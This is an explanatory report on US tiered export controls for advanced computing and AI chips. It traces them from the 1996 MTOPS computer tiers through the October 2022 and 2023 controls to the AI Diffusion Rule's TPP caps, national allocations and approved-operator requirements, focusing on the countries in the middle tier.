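# Tiered AI export controls and their effects on countries outside the top tier

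## How export controls sort countries and set thresholds

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, to whom, and for what purpose. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that companies use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

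The exporting government usually sorts foreign countries into tiers and gives all countries in a tier the same default treatment. It ties that treatment to a threshold, a technical limit such as the speed of a chip. Officials can move a country from one tier to another (re-tiering). They can also change the threshold, so that a chip that needed no permission last year needs it this year. Close allies can usually expect to keep their access, and embargoed rivals can usually expect refusal. This report focuses on the countries in between, for which a change can either expand or restrict their access.

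### How a license works

The United States controls exports of dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. An exporter has to work out whether each transaction needs a license, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The Commerce Control List, a catalogue within the regulations, gives each listed product a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS also sorts countries into groups, and one country can belong to several. Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rules still apply after the goods leave the United States. Selling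 a controlled server from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to a new owner in the same country is a "transfer". Either may need a new license.

A recipient's nationality can matter more than its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for advanced chips wherever it is located. A Chinese company's data center in France therefore needs a license for chips that a French company can buy without one.

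Once an exporter applies for a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials expect to approve the application unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse it, and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. In case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts, with no default answer.

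Until January 2026, applications to send advanced AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then moved the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. H200 exports still face a presumption of denial if the chips ship to China from a third country or go to a Chinese-owned company outside China. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when there is no presumption of denial. The presumption therefore works partly by deterring applications, so a count of refused licenses will understate its effect.

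Even with a presumption of approval, the buyer has to wait for an answer. BIS took longer on average to process applications in 2025 and early 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

For many years, remote access to computing power needed no license. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time abroad on chips that nobody could lawfully ship to it in Shanghai without a license. The November 2026 rule on five countries and remote access limited this practice.

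### The October 2022 controls and the three groups

The present system began as a measure against one country, China. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put controls on advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputer projects and chipmaking equipment, and on some work by Americans in support of those activities. A year later, BIS restated its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said that such chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools, and that China wanted them for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

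That second rule, of October 2023, also extended the controls to more countries. Exporters now needed a license to send the chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of friendlier states. BIS presumed denial for exports to D:5 countries and Macau. It presumed approval for the other countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in D:5 or Macau. The target was still China, and the added countries mattered mainly because chips might reach China through them.

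Two of the complaints companies made about the first rule also matter for third countries. One commenter told BIS that firms without specialist lawyers would "over-comply" by refusing sales that the rule allowed. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to follow, but it simplified the definition of a controlled chip. Another commenter asked for more warning before new controls took effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment. It allowed 30 days for most of the 2023 changes. The same argument applies to any future threshold, so buyers in third countries cannot count on much time to prepare.

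Three groups of countries come out of this:

- The **top tier** has the freest access. Its members are usually close allies of the exporting state.
- The **most restricted group** consists of countries to which exports are barred or presumptively refused. For AI chips it is D:5 plus Macau.
- The **middle group** is everyone else.

Which countries belong to the middle group depends on the rule in force, and American law has no official category by that name. In October 2023 the group was fairly small and consisted of countries that needed a license but could expect to get one. The three-tier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have made the group much larger.

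Countries can move between groups. The State Department took Cambodia off its list of arms-embargoed destinations in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it from D:5 the following February, as Miller & Chevalier report. Cambodia stayed in D:1. Under the terms of the 2023 rule, this moved it from presumed refusal to presumed approval because of a decision about arms sales. Countries can also move in the other direction. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS lists "downgrading the country's status" among the consequences it may impose on countries that tolerate evasion.

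### How American law reaches chips made abroad

Most advanced AI chips come from factories outside the United States, many from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require a license for a shipment of these chips from Taiwan to Vietnam, even though the shipment never enters American territory.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip falls under American jurisdiction if it meets three conditions. First, it is of a listed type, such as 3A090. Second, either the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as chip-design programs, or it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is the direct product of such technology. Testing equipment counts as essential. Third, the seller knows that the chip is going to a destination or company the rule covers. The November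 2024 version covered countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 outside the friendlier groups, and companies from D:5 or Macau anywhere in the world. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the scope is now worldwide.

In June 2026, the German manufacturer Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million under a related version of the rule, which covers sales to certain blacklisted companies. Two Bosch subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software in Germany, and their plants relied on equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of American technology. Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. BIS reasoned that the German-made goods therefore needed American licenses. It noted that Bosch's small export-control team had lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared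 in 2020.

This stops a country in the middle group from using the most obvious way around a license, buying from a factory outside the United States. Only chips made without the specified American tools would avoid the requirement, and such chips are scarce at the leading edge. Chinese chips also carry legal risk. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself violate US export controls.

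### Kinds of threshold

The commonest threshold for chips is **performance per chip**, and the American measure of it is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length stops a manufacturer from looking better or worse merely by quoting a different format. Take the Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it runs at roughly half the speed, and the product comes out almost the same. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. The official measure ignores that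 shortcut.)

3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some densely built chips with a lower TPP. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The January 2026 policy for China set an upper limit of 21,000 TPP and also limited how fast a chip can read its memory. The H200, which calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, is below both limits.

Other thresholds are based on the **number of chips**. The January 2026 policy also caps a seller's exports of a given chip to China and Macau at half the quantity the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. A buyer cannot tell from a data sheet whether a purchase falls within this cap, because the cap depends on other customers' purchases.

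The **computing power of a data center** is the sum of the TPP of its chips. A data center with 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 15.8 million, and dividing any total by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of this kind at 12 million. A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve, because if performance per chip doubles, the same total covers half as many chips.

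A **training computation** threshold applies to the model rather than the hardware, and counts all the operations used to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule set this threshold at 10^26 operations for models whose developers keep the trained parameters private, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. At the full 8-bit speed given above, 10,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform that many operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

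Finally, a government can base the threshold on **demonstrated ability**, meaning what a finished model does in tests, such as whether it can break into a defended computer network. This type of threshold most directly measures the danger that worries officials. It is also the hardest to plan around, because neither the developer nor a foreign customer can be certain whether a model will cross it until someone has built and tested the model.

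Any numerical measure can go out of date, as the American measure of computer performance has before. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials from four departments concluded that the old measure, millions of theoretical operations per second, no longer kept up with computer design. Clusters of cheap commodity processors scored much the same as specialized machines of far greater military significance. A government may therefore change the measure as well as the threshold, and either change can disrupt the plans of a buyer who considered only the existing threshold.

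### Three tests of a lasting consequence

A rule that sorts countries can cause a great deal of trouble while it is in force but have no lasting effect. Considering law, behavior and capability separately helps show whether it has one.

The legal test is whether the classification of countries survives after the rule that created it has ended. When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster point out. That part remains in force, but it does not preserve the list of tiers, so it does not fully meet the test.

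A rule has a lasting effect on behavior if investment, the choice of supplier or some other decision stays changed after the rule is gone. This can happen even if the rule never took effect, because companies and governments act on what they expect. It is hard to know what they would have done anyway. A government that builds its own data centers in 2026 may have wanted them since 2022, so the useful evidence is a plan that changed in response to the rule and did not change back.

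The third test, whether a gap in capability remains, is the hardest to meet. Many countries had far less computing power than the United States before these rules existed, so a gap counts only to the extent that the rule widened it and it stayed wider after access returned.

The main dates are these:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the license requirement to more countries.
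- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce that rule.
- **June 2026:** The US government restricts foreign access to Anthropic's models.
- **November 2026:** BIS issues its rule on five countries and remote access.

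## The American computer tiers of the 1990s

In January 1996, the US Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002) assigned every country to one of four "computer tiers". Exporters could ship any computer to the first tier and almost none to the fourth. For the two tiers in between, they needed a license only for machines above a set speed. This system is the closest precedent for the later AI chip tiers, and it lasted long enough to show how countries in the middle tiers fared.

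The limits were in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, this figure was calculated from a machine's design, without running a program. An ordinary 1998 desktop with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored about 408 MTOPS. By 1996, export rules classed computers as "high performance" starting at 2,000 MTOPS, about five times that desktop's score.

### Which countries were in which tier

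The full lists are in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The country counts come from *Export Controls* (1998), in which Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), audited the decision.

| Tier | Countries | Examples | What exporters could ship without a license in 1996 |
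|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Any computer |
| 2 | 106 | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Brazil, Poland, South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Estonia | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | 7 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost nothing |

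Tiers 2 and 3 made up a very mixed middle group of 156 out of 191 countries. China and Russia, which worried officials most, had the same limits as Israel. In the AI chip rules, by contrast, China is in the most restricted group.

Officials used their judgment to assign countries to tiers. GAO lists six factors they considered: weapons programs of concern, membership in nonproliferation and export control agreements, the quality of a country's own export controls, its relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. A government could improve its export controls on its own, but its relations with the United States depended partly on Washington. Officials were not always careful, and the 1996 rule listed Laos in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

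Being in Tier 2 seems to have done a country little harm. Officials expected to approve licenses for computers above 10,000 MTOPS, and few buyers wanted such machines. South Korea, a Tier 2 country, bought 331 American high-performance computers in fiscal years 1996 and 1997, more than the 307 bought by Japan, a Tier 1 country.

In Tier 3, the license rules depended on the computer's speed and the buyer. Anyone could buy a machine of up to 2,000 MTOPS. Between 2,000 and 7,000, the exporter needed a license only if the buyer was military or worked on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Above 7,000, every sale needed one. Officials would generally approve civilian applications and review military ones case by case. The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation, which an American company could ship to a civilian buyer in India without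 a license. Shipping the same workstation to an Indian missile laboratory required one.

This made the exporter responsible for telling the two kinds of buyer apart. Industry and government officials told GAO that companies often lacked the information to do so, especially in China. The rule also barred nationals of Tier 4 countries from using most computers exported this way, "either physically or computationally", so limits on remote access existed by the 1990s.

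### How officials chose the first limits

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned a Stanford University study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995). Its premises, restated in Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), were that controls make sense only if some important military problems need fast computers, countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the machines.

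Under these premises, the limit has to be higher than the speed of computers that are too common to control and lower than the speed that important military work requires. If ordinary computers become fast enough for that work, no sensible limit remains. In 1995 the Stanford team thought that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. It found many American military applications at about 7,000 and at 10,000 or more. The limits of 7,000 and 10,000 follow from those estimates.

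The limit of 2,000 for military buyers does not fit the study's finding that computers twice as fast were uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the limit or produce any record of the decision.

GAO's two larger complaints were that the study offered no data for its claim that the computers were uncontrollable, and that it did not assess what countries such as China or India could do with them, although that was part of its assignment. Its principal author answered that the government did not collect the necessary information. The Commerce Department replied that computing power was secondary in many of the uses that worried security officials and was not a "choke point" for military production. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. The second premise, about what particular countries could do, was therefore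 untested when the tiers began, and the Energy Department did not examine it for nuclear weapons until June 1998.

### Why the limits kept rising

Before the tiers, the Bureau of Export Administration defined a supercomputer by a single threshold, which was 195 MTOPS until the bureau's *Computers* (1994) raised it. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the later increases in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, written for the Congressional Research Service, and some of the figures come from the rules themselves. Tier 1 never had a limit.

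| Date of rule or announcement | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | no tiers yet | no tiers yet | Supercomputer threshold rises from 195 to 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | Military buyers in Tier 3: 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | Military buyers in Tier 3: 6,500 from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | Romania moves from Tier 3 to Tier 2 |
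| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | One limit for all Tier 3 buyers |
| January 2001 | Tier 2 merged into Tier 1 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | | 190,000 | Latvia moves from Tier 3 to Tier 1 |

The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years. The first increase came after three and a half years. The limit then rose about every six months until January 2001, because the Clinton administration had promised in July 1999 to review the policy twice a year (Federal Register, 2000).

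The main reason was that ordinary chips got faster. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reviewed the President's case for the July 1999 increase. It reported that by October 1999 a single Motorola G4 processor scored 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit for military buyers in Tier 3. A server with eight Pentium III Xeon processors scored 8,983, above the civilian limit of 7,000.

Officials responded by setting each limit just above a product that manufacturers were about to sell. Intel's eight-processor servers for mid-2000 were due to reach 12,251 MTOPS, and the new limit was 12,300. In August 2000 officials expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001 and set the limit at 28,000. The limit of 190,000 set in January 2002 matched a popular server with 32 Itanium processors. A buyer in Tier 3 could therefore expect the next limit to be higher and guess it fairly well from Intel's product plans.

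Clusters were a second reason, because a laboratory could link many cheap computers, each below the limit, into one system far above it. By 2000 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, when the Tier 3 limit was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective for this reason. One of the two clusters pictured in it was at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. But staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

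Foreign supply, the reason that industry urged on Congress, has the least evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on foreign suppliers, looked for companies that could replace American ones in Tier 3. It found three Japanese companies that competed worldwide, two of which reported no sales in Tier 3, and one German company with a few sales there. Japan and Germany had their own controls, and American companies reported no sales lost to foreign rivals. The supply that had become hard to control was mostly American processors, which companies could already ship to many civilian buyers in Tier 3 with little restriction.

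Some of the higher limits were better justified than others. In 1999 GAO pointed out that eight-processor servers had only just come on sale and that customers still had to go back to the manufacturer to add processors, so it was early to call such machines uncontrollable. GAO asked the Commerce Department to define "widely available" and "controllability", and Commerce answered that the terms required judgment. GAO's criticism is fair as applied to the timing and the particular numbers, but it is less persuasive against raising the limits in general, since single processors were by then exceeding limits that officials had written for supercomputers.

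### The ten-day notice

In 1997 investigators learned that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China without licenses. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty in a case involving 17 machines and paid a fine of $8.5 million. In November 1997 Congress passed a law under which exporters no longer decided alone whether a sale needed a license.

From February 1998, a company had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in Tier 3. Commerce had to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency within 24 hours, according to the rule's text as published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. The agencies then had ten days to object, and the company could ship without a license unless one of them did so in writing.

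For most sales, the only burden was the ten-day wait. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), an audit of the new law, covers the 938 notices that Commerce reviewed up to March 1999. The agencies let 828 of the proposed sales, or 88%, go ahead without a license.

Of the 101 sales that drew an objection, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without action. It returned some because the exporter had not supplied more information within 30 days and others because the customer had given up. These returns also blocked the sales, so counting only denials would miss 79 of the 85 blocked sales. In some cases the exporter withdrew and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

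American subsidiaries abroad told GAO that they had not lost sales to foreign vendors because of export control delays. But GAO finished that work in June 1998, only a few months after the notices began. There were also so few foreign vendors that a frustrated customer was more likely to wait or take a slower machine.

The law also slowed the relaxation of the rules. The President could raise the notice level only six months after justifying the change to Congress. So when the license limit for civilians rose to 12,300 in July 1999, the notice level stayed at 2,000 into early 2000. During those months, exporters had to file a notice before shipping a desktop computer with one of the faster new chips to Israel or Estonia.

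American officials also had to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived in a Tier 3 country. In the first year they inspected 104 of 390. These included 20 of the 29 computers in India and 42 of the 82 in Israel, but only one of the 191 in China, the country that most worried Congress. China had not allowed such visits before June 1998.

### India and Israel in the same tier

The 1996 tiers relaxed controls for most countries. American companies exported 25 high performance computers to Tier 3 countries in fiscal year 1995 and 171 in 1997, while license approvals for all countries fell from 395 to 42. GAO cautions that other causes may have contributed, and the definition of a high performance computer differs slightly between the two years.

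The tier did not settle what a particular country experienced, however. India and Israel had identical limits throughout:

| | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Exports, January 1996 to September 1997 | 19 machines, none with an individual license | 48 machines, 18 with an individual license |
| Notices, February 1998 to March 1999 | 39, with objections to 21 | 95, with objections to 10 |
| Approvals, November 1997 to August 1999 | 113 machines, 79 of them licensed because the buyer or use might be sensitive | 458 machines, 4 of them licensed for that reason |

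In the first period, the buyers who needed licenses were Israeli. By the last, about 70% of the machines approved for India needed a license because of the buyer or the intended use, compared with fewer than 1% of those approved for Israel. The change followed India's nuclear tests in May 1998 and the American sanctions imposed that June. Agencies objected to four sales to Indian organizations that had earlier received American computers without a license. They had some technical grounds for concern, since the Energy Department concluded that data from the tests now allowed India and Pakistan to make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

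Officials used the discretion that Tier 3 already gave them to treat India almost as if it had changed tiers, although no rule had moved it. Pakistan, which also tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, received no approvals in those 21 months. A middle-group country's published tier was thus a poor guide to how its buyers would fare after a diplomatic crisis.

Israel's better treatment also had limits. Commerce returned the applications for all ten contested sales to Israel, including one involving a university that the agencies suspected of links to weapons work.

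Countries were also formally moved between tiers, and the recorded moves of individual countries were all upward. A rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) then abolished Tier 2 and moved its remaining countries to Tier 1, including Romania, which had been in Tier 3 a year earlier.

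### The refused Cray and PARAM

American controls restricted India's access to computers long before the tiers existed. In the 1980s the United States refused India's request to buy a Cray X-MP supercomputer because it was concerned that India, a nuclear-capable state, might use it for weapons work. It did allow India to buy a smaller Cray for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a supercomputer at home, and in 1991 the center presented the first PARAM. Its designers linked many commercial processors and divided each problem among them, instead of relying on a few very fast custom processors as the Cray did.

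The order of events supports part of the common account that denial made India independent. The refusal came shortly before the program and gave Indian officials a strong argument for funding it.

India would probably have built a similar machine even without the refusal, though perhaps later and with less money. Its National Aerospace Laboratories had a parallel computer, Flosolver, running in 1986, and researchers in several countries were turning to parallel machines because commercial processors had become cheap.

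"Independence" also overstates the result. The first PARAM used British processors, and the later models that American officials knew of in 1998 used American ones. Energy Department officials believed the later models ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India did not let them test the machines. GAO judged that India, like China and Russia, still built computers in small numbers and of lower quality and power than the leading countries did. Indian buyers also kept ordering American computers, as the 113 approvals show. The program gave India a machine that no foreign government could withhold and engineers who could design large systems, but India still depended on foreign chips. The refusal came years before the tiers began in 1996, so none of this was an effect of them.

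### What lasted

Tier 2 disappeared after five years, but Tiers 1, 3 and 4 were still in force in January 2006, when McLoughlin and Fergusson described them. By then the arguments for them had weakened. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete five years before the tiers began. In January 2001 President Clinton said that he supported ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but that the law of 1997 obliged him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's requirements. Tier 3 lasted because Congress had written it into a statute, so a President who wanted to drop it could only keep raising the limit.

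The evidence for a lasting change in behavior is much weaker. American companies still dominated the market in 1998, and the Tier 3 countries bought more from them each year as the limits allowed. Laboratories in Tier 3 learned to build clusters, but American universities that faced no controls did too, which makes it hard to attribute this to the tiers.

China, India and Russia were well behind in building fast computers in 1998, as they had been before 1996. The tiers may have slowed some of their laboratories, and India's certainly waited longer for machines after its nuclear tests. For ordinary computers, any such delay soon stopped mattering. By 2004 new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a license for sale to any Tier 3 buyer in 1996. For the fastest computers, it is still unclear whether the tiers made a difference, because nobody collected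 the evidence. In December 2000 GAO was still complaining that the government had not worked out what individual countries could do with these machines.

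## The three-tier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world's countries into three tiers for AI chip exports. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. The rule restricted the total computing power that a country or company could accumulate, whereas the computer tiers of the 1990s had restricted the speed of a single machine and had usually let buyers order any number of slower ones.

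BIS gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No record therefore exists of how the limits would have worked in practice, and their likely effects have to be inferred from the rule's text.

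### Who was in which tier

The rule required a license for advanced AI chips worldwide, then exempted some countries and set limits for others.

The top tier consisted of 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The official list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), has 19 names because it includes the United States. Sources that count only foreign countries, such as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, give 18.

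A company in a top-tier country could buy any number of chips without a license if its ultimate parent was also based in a top-tier country. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models, without permission from BIS. An Indian company's data center in Germany would have needed a license for a large order of chips that a German competitor could buy without one.

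BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. Every remaining country went into the middle group. The rule does not list them, but Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries with capped imports. They had little in common. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same tier as Yemen.

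The rule put several countries in different tiers than in the 1990s. South Korea and Taiwan, which were in Tier 2 in 1996, were now in the top tier. Turkey and Mexico, which had been in Tier 1, and Poland, which had reached Tier 1 in 1999, were now in the middle tier.

The rule would have made access harder for some countries in the middle group and easier for others. Polish companies stood to lose because they had needed no license under the 2023 controls. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for every advanced chip, and CSIS notes that the rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

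### Why BIS drew the line there

The main official reason for the rule was the risk of diversion, in which chips or models sold to an acceptable buyer end up with an unacceptable one. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. It argued that any export carries some risk of diversion, even one to a close ally with good controls of its own.

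The other reason was that BIS expected the next generation of AI models to make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Training such a model takes thousands of chips working together. The earlier controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from the Chinese military, and the new rule was meant to ensure that large clusters were built only where the risk of misuse was low.

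BIS wanted some exports to continue because it expected foreign users to find valuable applications that American firms would miss, and thought American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. It also wanted the technology to spread in stages, so that officials could study the dangers of each generation of models before the weights and the largest clusters were distributed worldwide.

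Two criteria decided which countries joined the top tier. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology. The country also had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests shared by the United States and its allies. A government could not easily meet this second criterion by tightening its customs checks, because the criterion does not concern diversion.

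In the rule, BIS did not estimate how many chips had been diverted or explain why it placed any particular country in its tier. The think tank CSIS plausibly infers that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement closely matched its own, which might explain why Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states were left out of the top tier.

Diversion risk also does not explain why nearly all middle-group countries had the same limit, since the risk surely differs between Switzerland and Yemen. CSIS suggests that officials knew they could not police every sale, so they tried to reduce the number of surplus chips that might leak to China. On this view, the cap was partly a substitute for enforcement, and it restricted even countries with good enforcement.

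### The routes open to a middle-group buyer

BIS stated its limits in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and dividing the limits by that number gives almost exactly round numbers of chips, which suggests that officials first chose the limits as numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP.

| Route | What the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Each buyer, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
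| National allocation | All licensed sales to a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National allocation after government assurances | The same | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 100,000 |
| National approved operator | Each approved company in each country | 1,582.5 million at the end of 2025, 5,064 million in 2027 | 100,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal approved operator (top-tier companies only) | Each approved company in each middle-group country | 7% of the company's own total | Depends on the company |

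Small orders needed no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) counted purchases per ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to sign a statement that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send it to BIS within 30 days. A shipment of more than about 200 H100s required advance notice to BIS. The seller also had to ship directly to the buyer. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, confirms that sales through distributors did not qualify, which would have been awkward for small buyers that normally buy servers through them.

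These purchases did not reduce the national allocation, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Fifty separate universities, hospitals and companies could in principle have bought 85,000 H100s a year between them, more than the whole national allocation. But no single owner would have had enough chips for the large clusters that worried BIS.

Two other exceptions allowed ordinary trade to continue. One covered chips that manufacturers do not design or sell for data centers, such as those in gaming computers. The other let private companies in the middle group hold chips to build into servers or store for shipment, as long as they recorded what came in and went out. A factory that assembled servers for export therefore did not use up its country's allocation.

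**The national allocation** covered orders too large for the small-order exception. BIS presumed approval of license applications until a country's licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, and after that its policy was to deny them. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the total, and BIS subtracted chips that broke down or left the country. Each application needed a purchase order, and a license was generally valid for one year, while most export licenses last four.

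The rule had no method for dividing a country's allocation among its buyers, so a company that applied late could have found none left. The allocation also did not depend on a country's size, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Iceland, with about 400,000.

In early 2025, 50,000 H100s was a substantial amount of computing power. CSIS estimates that they would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 A100s, an older chip with a TPP of about 5,000. The national allocation had about six times the total TPP of that cluster.

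Government assurances could raise the allocation by up to 100%. The foreign government had to commit to protecting the chips in line with American national security interests. The rule did not specify the terms of this commitment, which left them to negotiation. BIS reserved a place in the regulations to list the countries that had given assurances, and that list was empty in the version of February 25, 2025.

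### Approved operators

The largest quantities went to "validated end users", companies that BIS had approved in advance. There were two kinds. National status was open to companies from the middle group and covered data centers in one country. Universal status was open only to companies based in the top tier, and one approval covered every country outside the most restricted group. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), another notice to exporters, announced that the system for reporting shipments had codes for both by January 29, 2025.

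A company with national status could have about 40,000 H100s in a country in the first quarter of 2025. The limit rose each quarter, to 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 270,000 by the end of 2026, and stayed at 320,000 throughout 2027. These chips did not count against the national allocation of 50,000, and each approved company had its own limit. A country with three approved companies could therefore have reached 960,000 H100s in 2027, so for a country with large ambitions, getting its companies approved mattered far more than the national allocation.

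To be approved, operators had to meet a U.S. government security standard for sensitive data and pass yearly checks by an accredited auditor. The rule's requirements included a ban on windows in the core server area and a 15-minute response time for guards if the site relied on intrusion alarms. Operators also had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from China, keep former employees of the Chinese government or military out of the building unless escorted, and report their chips to BIS twice a year.

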